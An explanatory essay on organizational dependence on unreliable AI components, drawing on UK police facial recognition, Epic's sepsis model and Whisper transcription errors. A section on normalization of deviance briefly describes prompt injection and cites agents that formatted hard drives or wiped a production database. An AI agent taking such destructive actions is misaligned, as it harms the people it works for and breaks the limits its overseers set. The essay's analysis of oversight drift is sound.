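# How organizations come to depend on AI components they know are unreliable

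## What it means to depend on an unreliable AI component

An AI component is a trained model, or a service built on one, whose output feeds a larger process. Examples include the face-matching algorithm inside a police database and a language model that drafts replies for a customer-service team. Organizations often use such components in important work knowing that they make errors, and some later find the components hard to limit or remove.

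British police forces kept using a facial recognition algorithm after police chiefs learned in September 2024 that it was biased. Forces use it to identify suspects by comparing pictures from CCTV or phones with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all forces share. The algorithm was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher confidence threshold, so two faces had to look more alike before the system listed a possible match. This reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition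 technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, describes the episode using the council's documents. The algorithm stayed in use while the Home Office, the interior ministry, prepared a replacement.

### Reliability, and who knows about the errors

Reliability means the component's error rate in actual use, on the pictures, people and decisions it handles there. A benchmark, which is a standard test on a fixed set of examples, can only estimate that rate.

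A face search can miss a person whose photograph is in the database, or it can return somebody else. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory reports that the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches where the database held one. That figure covers only misses. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a face anyway. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the laboratory measured this rate at 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The rate depends on the match threshold, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often the system returns the wrong person in practice.

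Organizations also sometimes apply one product's accuracy figures to another. In a 2023 public factsheet, *Police use of Facial Recognition*, the Home Office answered a question about non-white faces by citing 100% accuracy with no false matches. That result came from algorithms that two forces, South Wales and the Metropolitan Police, were using, but the national database ran on a different one, from the company Cognitec. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*, campaigners noticed that Essex Police had similarly justified the threshold for its live cameras with tests of a rival vendor's software.

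When the police inspectorate examined retrospective facial recognition searches in 2026, it found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Home Office policy requires a trained operator and then an investigator to review every match and look for other evidence. But *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage of the inspection, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. The error rate that matters to a wrongly suspected person is that of the whole process, including the people who are supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

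Known unreliability is an error rate or failure that the organization had heard about, had measured, or could have read about in the supplier's documents. Some people in an organization may know about a failure before others do. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), in the written answer *Police*, told Parliament that the department received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024 and that ministers first learned of the bias that October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, heard about it only in late November 2025, about twenty months after the department received the findings. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

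### The switch-off test

Adoption is easy to count. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches of this kind by UK police in the year to March 2026. That figure shows that officers use the tool a lot, but not what would happen without it.

An organization depends on a component when removing it would leave the organization worse off than if it had never adopted it. Either way, the organization goes without the component's benefits, but removal also creates extra work, such as retraining people, rebuilding an old procedure, and clearing the backlog that piles up in the meantime.

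A simple question gives a first estimate. If someone switched the component off tonight, what would stop, and for how long? The answer turns mostly on the fallback, which is the way people would do the work without the component. It will usually fall into one of three grades:

- Inconvenience. The work carries on tomorrow, a little slower or at a higher price. A team that loses its automatic meeting summaries goes back to taking notes.
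- Backlog. A fallback exists but cannot carry the full load, so some work waits for days or weeks. Clerks can type in invoices that a model used to read, but only if there are enough clerks.
- Halted work. Nobody can do the task another way, or a rule forbids going ahead without the component's output. A bank that may not release payments until a fraud model has scored them stops paying when the model stops.

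How often people use a component is a poor guide to how much the organization depends on it. Thousands of employees may use a writing assistant every hour and lose little when it is unavailable, while the company may be unable to run payroll without a model it uses once a month.

Police face search looks like a case of backlog. The Home Office factsheet cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the technology and typically minutes with it. South Wales Police was an early and keen user, and the study covers only that force, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Detectives identified suspects before the tool existed and presumably could do so again without it, though more slowly and in fewer cases.

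Raising the threshold in 2024 was close to a partial switch-off, so it is better evidence of what a switch-off would do than anyone's guess. The Home Office puts national use at around 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, a fall from 56% to 14% means roughly 10,500 fewer searches a month that returned a face to follow up. The percentages don't show how many of the missing faces belonged to the right person, and the decision to keep or lift the restriction should have depended on that number. If most were false leads, the forces lost little and avoided the work of chasing them, but if many were correct, some offenders went unidentified.

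A rule can raise an organization's grade of dependence on a component without any change in the technology. In spring 2025, some months after police chiefs learned of the bias, the inspectorate recommended that forces search the national database before closing an investigation. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate wanted such a rule in place by June. Under a strict version of that rule, a search that had sped up one part of an investigation would become a requirement for closing it, and officers could not properly close a case while the search was down.

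### Technical debt

Technical debt is programmers' term for the future maintenance work that a team takes on by building something quickly. The metaphor goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a conference report on a program for managers of short-term securities. Cunningham wrote that releasing a first version of code "is like going into debt." The principal is the rewrite that the team still owes, and the interest is the time people spend working around code that is not quite right.

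Cunningham defended the practice, within limits. Customers got a working product sooner, and the program needed large revisions anyway because their market kept producing new kinds of securities. Working out every detail before writing any code would have been like paying the full price up front instead of borrowing. A little debt was fine if a rewrite followed promptly, and modular code made the rewrite practical. If nobody did the rewrite, the load of unfinished work could eventually bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

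The police algorithm is a mild example of this. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released the version the police used in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. Forces were still searching with the 2020 version at the end of 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates only that version, so it is hard to say how much of the bias an upgrade would have removed.

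The technical debt metaphor doesn't fully fit AI components, because some of their running costs never go away. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) distinguishes technical debt from what it calls stochastic tax in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. It treats debt as a stock that good engineering can reduce, and stochastic tax as a flow, the recurring cost of checking outputs, repeating failed runs, sending doubtful cases to a person and retesting after every change. This cost arises because the same request can produce different behavior on different occasions, so it would remain even if the organization had no technical debt.

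Their model of how debt grows is useful for anyone judging dependence. It scores each kind of debt between 0 and 1. The next period's score is the current score, less whatever repair work removes, plus two additions:

new debt = α × (pressure to change × share of changes made by shortcut × weakness of governance) + ζ × (platform volatility × exposure to the platform)

α and ζ are weights that a team would have to estimate. The factors inside each bracket are multiplied, so a team that takes no shortcuts adds nothing through the first term, but the second term can still rise. When a supplier changes its model or safety policy, every customer who built closely around the old one has new work to do, however careful they were. Hydari and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simulated accounts-payable process, so it is better used as a list of things to look for than as a source of numbers.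 Machine learning also brings forms of debt that ordinary software mostly lacks, such as other teams using a model's output without its owners' knowledge.

### Switching costs, lock-in and path dependence

Switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one supplier or model to another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting afresh. The reference page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states that switching is worthwhile only if the present value of the gain from the new technology exceeds the cost of switching. Otherwise, staying is the sensible choice for each user, even when everyone would be better off if they all moved together.

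An organization can depend on a type of AI component without being locked in to one supplier. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm which, it says, can run at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups, so it is hard to describe the police as locked in to Cognitec. They found it difficult to give up the leads they got from face search, whoever supplied it.

Economists call the adoption of a technology path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as the technology's present merits. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the survival of the QWERTY keyboard to the spread of touch typing, which tied typists' skills to one layout. David named three conditions that favor this outcome: parts that have to fit together, benefits that grow with the number of users, and investments that are hard to undo. *Competing Technologies,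 Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a model in which each technology improves as more people adopt it to show that early chance events can lock an economy into a path that is not necessarily efficient. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift it, and people's expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

Railways are a less disputed example than keyboards. New lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers favored another, according to the economic-history entry *Path Dependence*. The keyboard story has had determined critics, some of whom argue that QWERTY is the most efficient layout. David was still answering them years later in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* Whoever is right about keyboards, an organization may use an AI component everywhere because it happened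 to be in the first pilot project, so its wide use is weak evidence that it is good.

### Restriction, rollback and withdrawal

People who say an organization should "stop using" a component may mean any of three measures. A restriction limits what the component may do or who may use it, or sets rules for how people must check its output. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. A withdrawal removes the component completely.

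Remedies for an unreliable component can have very different drawbacks. Raising the match threshold, a restriction, cut the number of searches that returned results by three quarters. A rollback would have made little sense, because earlier versions of the police system had similar problems with bias and performed worse. Home Office tests after the 2021 upgrade found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, as Wilding and Boffey report. Withdrawing the system would have ended the correct matches as well as the wrong ones and left every force to rely on its fallback. In the end, the forces returned to the old threshold, reissued their training and guidance, and waited for the new algorithm.

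### Whether dependence raises the bar for action

In theory, dependence should raise the level of harm at which an organization or a regulator will act. Suppose a component brings benefits worth £1 million a year, causes harm worth £1.2 million a year and would cost £500,000 to remove. An organization that knew this beforehand would not adopt it. One that already has it and looks only a year ahead will keep it, because removal would cost £1.5 million, including the lost benefits, and prevent £1.2 million of harm. An organization that looks three years ahead will remove it, because removal would then cost £3.5 million and prevent £3.6 million of harm. Dependence of this sort keeps a harmful component in use for longest where managers plan over short periods.

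The police case is consistent with this pattern but does not prove it. The forces may have objected because they had come to depend on the leads. They may equally have objected because the leads were valuable, in which case they would have accepted the same bias when they first got the tool. One way to distinguish these explanations is to ask whether the organization would adopt the component today, knowing what it now knows. The Home Office chose a replacement without the bias, which suggests that it would not buy the old algorithm again, though it continued to use it.

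Depending on an imperfect tool can still be reasonable, because every fallback makes errors too. Detectives working from memory and witness descriptions also pick out the wrong people. The Home Office describes a murder in a Coventry nightclub where a search of the national database quickly matched a bystander's pictures to a man who is now serving a life sentence. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

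The checks behind that record were patchy, which limits how far it should reassure anyone. The 2026 inspection found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. According to Bot Mutiny, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without ever learning why. Errors that nobody records will not appear in a count of wrongful arrests. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, also objected on principle, telling Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The forces that the higher threshold would have disadvantaged were able to complain about it, and did, while most people wrongly flagged under the lower threshold do not know that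 it happened.

To judge a case like this, an assessor first establishes what the organization knew and how quickly the component spread, and then which systems, data, suppliers and people now rely on it. The assessor can only then estimate the losses from restricting or withdrawing the component, and compare that estimate with what happened when companies and governments imposed such measures.

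## Establishing what the organization knew and why it went ahead

Evidence that an organization knew about a component's errors usually comes from the supplier's documents, the organization's own tests, studies by outsiders, or complaints from users.

Supplier documents are the quickest to check. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a paper from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, recommends that developers fill out two standard forms: a datasheet, which describes the data behind a model, and a model card, which gives the model's intended uses. If an organization uses the component for something the supplier advised against, a warning was available to it.

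Local tests matter more because they measure errors on the organization's own cases. For each test, an assessor needs the date, the sample and the names of the people who received the result. Complaints often precede any test, though they seldom include an error rate. They appear in help-desk tickets, meeting minutes and the list of alerts that staff have silenced.

These records support one of three findings:

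- The organization knew. A dated record shows that someone with the power to restrict the component had received the error rate or the description of the failure. The date can differ by person, as it did for Home Office officials and their ministers in the face search case.
- It could have known. The information was already in writing where the organization could get it, but nothing shows that anyone in charge read it.
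- It did not look. Nobody had measured the errors on the organization's own cases, although it had the data to do so.

The last finding is the hardest to prove because a test that was never run leaves no records. It helps to ask whether the organization set an acceptable error rate before switching the component on, and what that rate was. If it never set one, it probably wasn't measuring errors.

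### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

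Wong's team reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but Wong's team got 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) made the common mistake of reporting this as the model being correct 63% of the time.

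With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of all hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

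Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. A later Michigan study supports this. According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection.

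Epic disputed the 2021 result. It told Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Wong's team had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also pointed to the 183 patients. Epic told the Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, that the researchers had also defined sepsis differently and ignored two published studies of the product. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition, but he considered that definition less useful for patients.

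The argument about tuning matters for establishing who knew what. If the model needed local tuning, every hospital needed to test it locally, and a hospital that switched it on without doing so had not checked whether it worked there. Results varied so much between hospitals that none could safely rely on another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, or from worse than guessing to good.

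Epic told Becker's that it had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Epic was therefore rebuilding the model while defending the old version. This doesn't prove that Epic knew how badly the old version performed in hospitals, since software companies revise their products all the time. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that the company's documents now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

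In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the new version performed better than the old one, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. False alarms remained a problem. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

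More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, according to the same paper. By then the Michigan results had been public for four years and the replacement for three, so these organizations could have known about both. A 2026 meta-analysis put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65, and Epic replied to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies in it concerned first-generation models. That is a fair defense of the new version, but the result still applies to hospitals that run the old one.

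Some of those 100 organizations may be running the model without anyone relying on it, though. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off.

Two 2026 studies show why it is better to evaluate a model before depending on it. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran the new version of its sepsis model silently for almost six months, storing the scores where clinicians could not see them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, could therefore report an AUC of 0.89 and roughly nine patients to evaluate for each true case before the hospitals had committed to anything. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because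 their four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Invented text in medical transcription

Speech-to-text software ordinarily fails by mishearing words. Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in 2022, also sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of research interviews through Whisper in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings twice because they expected invented text to change between runs and real speech to be transcribed much the same way. They then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand and found that Whisper had invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4% of all recordings. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs.

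About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as imaginary violence, a made-up relationship or a false health condition. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings, compared with 1.2% for the others), and the researchers suspect this is because those speakers pause for longer. Services from five rival companies invented nothing on the same 187 recordings, but the comparison favors them a little because the researchers chose recordings on which Whisper had failed.

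Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI's disclosures advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains." Nabla told the reporters that it was aware of the hallucinations and was working to reduce them. Any hospital that asked which model the tool ran on could have known about them too.

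The 1.4% figure may not reflect how often Nabla's tool invented text, because Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language. The tool also erased the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said. A doctor reviewing the draft could check it only against memory. When a component deletes the evidence of its own errors, a low number of reported errors gives an assessor almost no evidence that it is reliable.

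OpenAI did improve the model. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. In the spring it had done so in 312 of 374 runs on those recordings, so the drop is too large to be chance. But Whisper is free to download, and an organization that runs its own copy keeps the old flaws until someone replaces it. Other models have also been trained on Whisper's transcripts, which is why *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that a defect in Whisper can spread to other systems.

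Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that a later version of Whisper, large-v3, still produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) takes this result as its starting point. The clips were a stress test, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in an ordinary consultation, except perhaps while the doctor is examining the patient and nobody is talking.

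Newer tools called AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Ontario's auditor found that a scribe used by the province's doctors had included details in its notes that nobody had mentioned, according to AI Productivity's *Ontario Auditor*, which relays a CBC News report. In the United States, the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of the same staged patient visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and the clinicians wrote better notes, according to Respiratory Therapy's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. The gap was especially large in a back pain case, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. The researchers concluded that clinicians should treat AI notes as drafts to review and edit.

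### The arithmetic of checking

An unreliable tool can easily be worth using. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. A tool drafts it in 5 minutes, a person spends 15 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in five is bad enough that the person has to do the whole task by hand. The average time per task is

5 + 15 + (1/5 × 60) = 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes.

If a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and drafting it with an AI tool and checking the result take 20, a tool that fails 20% of the time brings the average down to 32 minutes, even when every failure means redoing the task by hand. The tool would save time at any failure rate below two in three. Someone who distrusts the tool may still use it every day because they have calculated that it saves time.

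Skipping the check cuts the time to 5 minutes but lets through one bad result in every five. The table includes no errors for work done by hand, although people make mistakes too.

| Way of working | Minutes per task | Tasks in an 8-hour day | Bad results per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Draft, with a check that catches everything | 32 | 15 | 0 |
| Draft, with a check that catches four bad drafts in five | 29.6 | 16 | 4 |
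| Draft, no check | 5 | 96 | 20 |

In these figures, a checker who misses one bad draft in five takes less time on average, because there is less work to redo. A manager who tracks only time will mistake this carelessness for efficiency.

Skipping the check cuts the time from 32 minutes to 5. Those 27 minutes are nearly half of the 55 saved by going from 60 minutes to 5. On average, one error gets through for every five skipped checks, so the organization saves 5 × 27 = 135 minutes of work per error. If an error costs the organization less than that in complaints, corrections and compensation, it gains by not checking, however much the error harms anyone else.

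The temptation to drop the check grows as the tool improves. If only one draft in a hundred is bad, checking and redoing take 15.6 minutes per task, so the organization spends 26 hours of work for every error it catches. Many managers would then drop the check. Whether they should depends on how much harm one error can do. It may well be worth 26 hours to catch a wrong drug in a patient's record, but not to catch an awkward sentence in a newsletter.

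Supervised use turns into reliance when the organization plans around the speed of unchecked work. Suppose a manager sees how quickly the AI produces drafts and sets a target of 30 tasks a day, or 16 minutes each. Drafting takes 5 minutes, which leaves 11 for a proper check that takes 15. The handbook may still require a person to review every draft, but nobody can do that and meet the target. Restoring the checks would reduce output to 24 tasks a day, so it now looks like a cut in service.

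The gains from AI scribes can be small when doctors are supposed to review everything. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports $167 a month per clinician in extra revenue from seeing more patients, and no significant change in the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours. A hospital that bought scribes hoping for more has a reason to ask for quicker reviews. Nabla told Burke and Schellmann that its tool required clinicians to edit and approve each note, and that this requirement could change.

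### Use and distrust in the same people

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey of software developers. In it, 84% of respondents said they used AI tools in their work or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them distrusted tools they used or planned to use.

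DORA, a research program at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals the same year. It found that 90% used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. By the same reasoning, at least 20% were in both groups. Neither sample was random. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, so distrusting it is less of a problem for them than it would be for a doctor.

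Given the arithmetic, these overlaps are expected if people who distrust the tool check its output. They would be alarming if those people had stopped checking, and the headline figures don't show which is happening. An organization surveying its staff should therefore ask both whether they trust the tool and how long they spent checking the last output they approved.

### Normalization of deviance

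The sum explains why a person might skip one check. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an account of how a whole organization comes to accept a known fault. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a sequence that repeated over several years. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. They reported it as a possible danger, studied it, and concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe. Managers then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. From then on the damage counted as normal, so the next, slightly worse damage had to be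 judged only against the last. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She stressed that people were mostly following NASA's procedures at each step, and that the drift was far easier to see afterward.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, so other software should check their output before it triggers any important action. Companies nonetheless let models take such actions directly. Usually this goes well, and teams relax their oversight because "it worked last time." A shortcut meant to be temporary becomes standard practice, and eventually nobody remembers what the safeguard was for.

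Rehberger's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Past success is poor evidence of safety here, because perhaps nobody has attacked yet. In a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Simon Willison (2025) writes that he had been wondering whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused a loss that made headlines. Rehberger's examples include agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. He doesn't measure how many organizations have dropped a check they once had, so his essay is better evidence that the drift can happen than that it is common.

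Before the shuttle disaster, engineers saw O-ring damage and recorded it, much as people who use these tools see mistakes every day. But the engineers had not seen the catastrophe that the damage could lead to. Frequent small errors don't rule out this kind of drift, and may encourage it if each one turns out to be harmless.

The analogy fits best when errors are hard to notice. Nurses and doctors saw the sepsis model's false alarms all the time, and they responded by trusting it less, which is the opposite of what Rehberger fears. But its missed cases set off no alarm, and an invented sentence in a clinical note reads just like the sentences around it. Even so, people sometimes follow a machine that is plainly failing. MITRE cites an experiment in which 42 people had a robot to guide them out of a simulated fire, and 37 kept following it after it had passed obvious exits and got lost.

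Drift also requires a standard to drift from. A hospital that never said how many errors it would tolerate hasn't normalized them, because it never looked at them. Where a standard exists, an assessor can compare the review rule at launch with what people do now, for instance by measuring how soon after a draft appears someone approves it. Faster approval looks like drift unless it followed a test showing fewer errors, in which case the organization has learned from the evidence.

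### Other reasons for going ahead

Organizations also adopt faulty tools for reasons that have little to do with drift. Rehberger partly blames competitive pressure, and companies plausibly rush to avoid falling behind. Much of the pressure on hospitals came instead from federal agencies, which judge them on their sepsis rates, and from international guidelines. Wong and colleagues note that these guidelines strongly recommend screening, which led many US hospitals to adopt automated tools. A hospital could show that it had a sepsis alarm even if the alarm worked poorly.

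The people who choose a tool are often not the people who use it. Epic's model came as part of the records system, so an executive who would never receive its alerts could turn it on with little effort. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that hospitals should validate such models before adopting them "out of ease or convenience." If this explains a given case, the complaints will have come from one part of the organization and the decision to continue from another, which an assessor can check in internal records.

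The harm often falls on people outside the organization. A patient lives with the invented diagnosis, and a deaf person reading captions can't tell which words Whisper made up. Organizations seem to respond faster to errors that hurt them. British police chiefs reversed their higher match threshold within a month when forces complained of lost leads, and some hospitals turned off sepsis alerts that were wasting doctors' time. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they fit the 135-minute calculation, in which it is never worth spending time to catch an error that does the organization no harm.

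The most respectable reason for going ahead is that the tool will probably get better. Epic's model and Whisper both improved a great deal, so people who bet on this in 2021 or 2023 were right. But only those who installed the newer versions benefited, and more than 100 organizations were still running Epic's first version three years after the second came out. An organization that says it was waiting for a better version should be able to show when it expected one and whether it installed and tested that version once it was released.

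## Measuring how fast the component became part of critical work

The faster a component spread, the less time the organization had to act on a known fault while it was still easy to do so. To measure the speed, an assessor needs the component's release date and the dates when someone first used it for real work, when its use became routine, and when the organization could no longer do the work without it.

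Invoices, login records and the creation dates of access keys usually show when the component was first used. The start of routine use needs a definition, such as the first month in which the component handled more than half of the tasks it could have handled. The number of user accounts is a poor measure of routine use because it counts someone who tried the component once the same as someone who uses it for every case.

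Organizations rarely record when the manual fallback stopped being adequate, so an assessor can usually only narrow the date to a range. Suppose clerks cleared a full day's invoices by hand during an outage in March, but a similar outage in November left them with a two-week backlog. The fallback became inadequate sometime between March and November. If there has been no outage or drill, the best available date is the last time people did the work by hand at full volume.

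Even if nobody leaves or forgets how to do the work by hand, the workload can also outgrow what people could handle without the component. Suppose ten people can each process 8 cases a day by hand, or 80 in total. A component lets them process 150, and the organization starts accepting 150. Without the component, they could now handle only 53% of the cases. The share of incoming work that people could do unaided is worth tracking because growth alone can lower it.

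Some organizations never had a fallback. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to the consultancy McKinsey's latest annual AI survey said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. If such a company later loses its coding tool, it has no earlier product to go back to, and its programmers must maintain code they may never have read.

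### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI use record whether people have used it and sometimes how often. The answers can show when people first used a tool and roughly when its use became routine, but not whether anyone could still manage without it.

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. Every two weeks it sends questions to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to a consultant's chart of the same data (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's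 AI use, every two weeks*). The new wording therefore raised the share by about as many percentage points as the next eleven months of growth.

The bureau changed the question again on October 19, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* still put the share at a quarter in December, though answers to the new wording may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

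Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because they define use differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's method with that of Ramp, a company that sees what businesses pay for. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covers Gallup's polling of workers, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) covers another survey of workers.

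| Source of the figure | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in its payment data | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
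| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| GenAI Adoption Tracker, May 2026 | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Used generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | At least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Daily | 16% |

Company size explains part of the gap between the Census Bureau's and McKinsey's figures. The bureau counts a five-person shop and a national bank as one business each, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. In the Census figures that Willison charted, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses either, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using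 AI technology?* (2026) summarizes the Ramp data as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI.

Many people can also use a tool without depending on it much. The tracker Nordqvist describes estimates that generative AI took up 6.3% of all work hours in May and saved 2.2%. If users work the same hours as everyone else, the saving comes to about two hours per user in a 40-hour week, so losing the tool would be an inconvenience for the average user. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But one payroll team could lose its fallback with little effect on the average for a whole workforce.

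### Timing a single tool

The cases described earlier give rough estimates of how long this took. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals within three years of its release, and within eight years at least four health systems depended on its alerts. In British policing, about five years passed between Cognitec's release of its 2020 software and the inspectorate's recommendation that forces search the database before closing a case. Nobody set out to time either process, so both estimates could be off by years.

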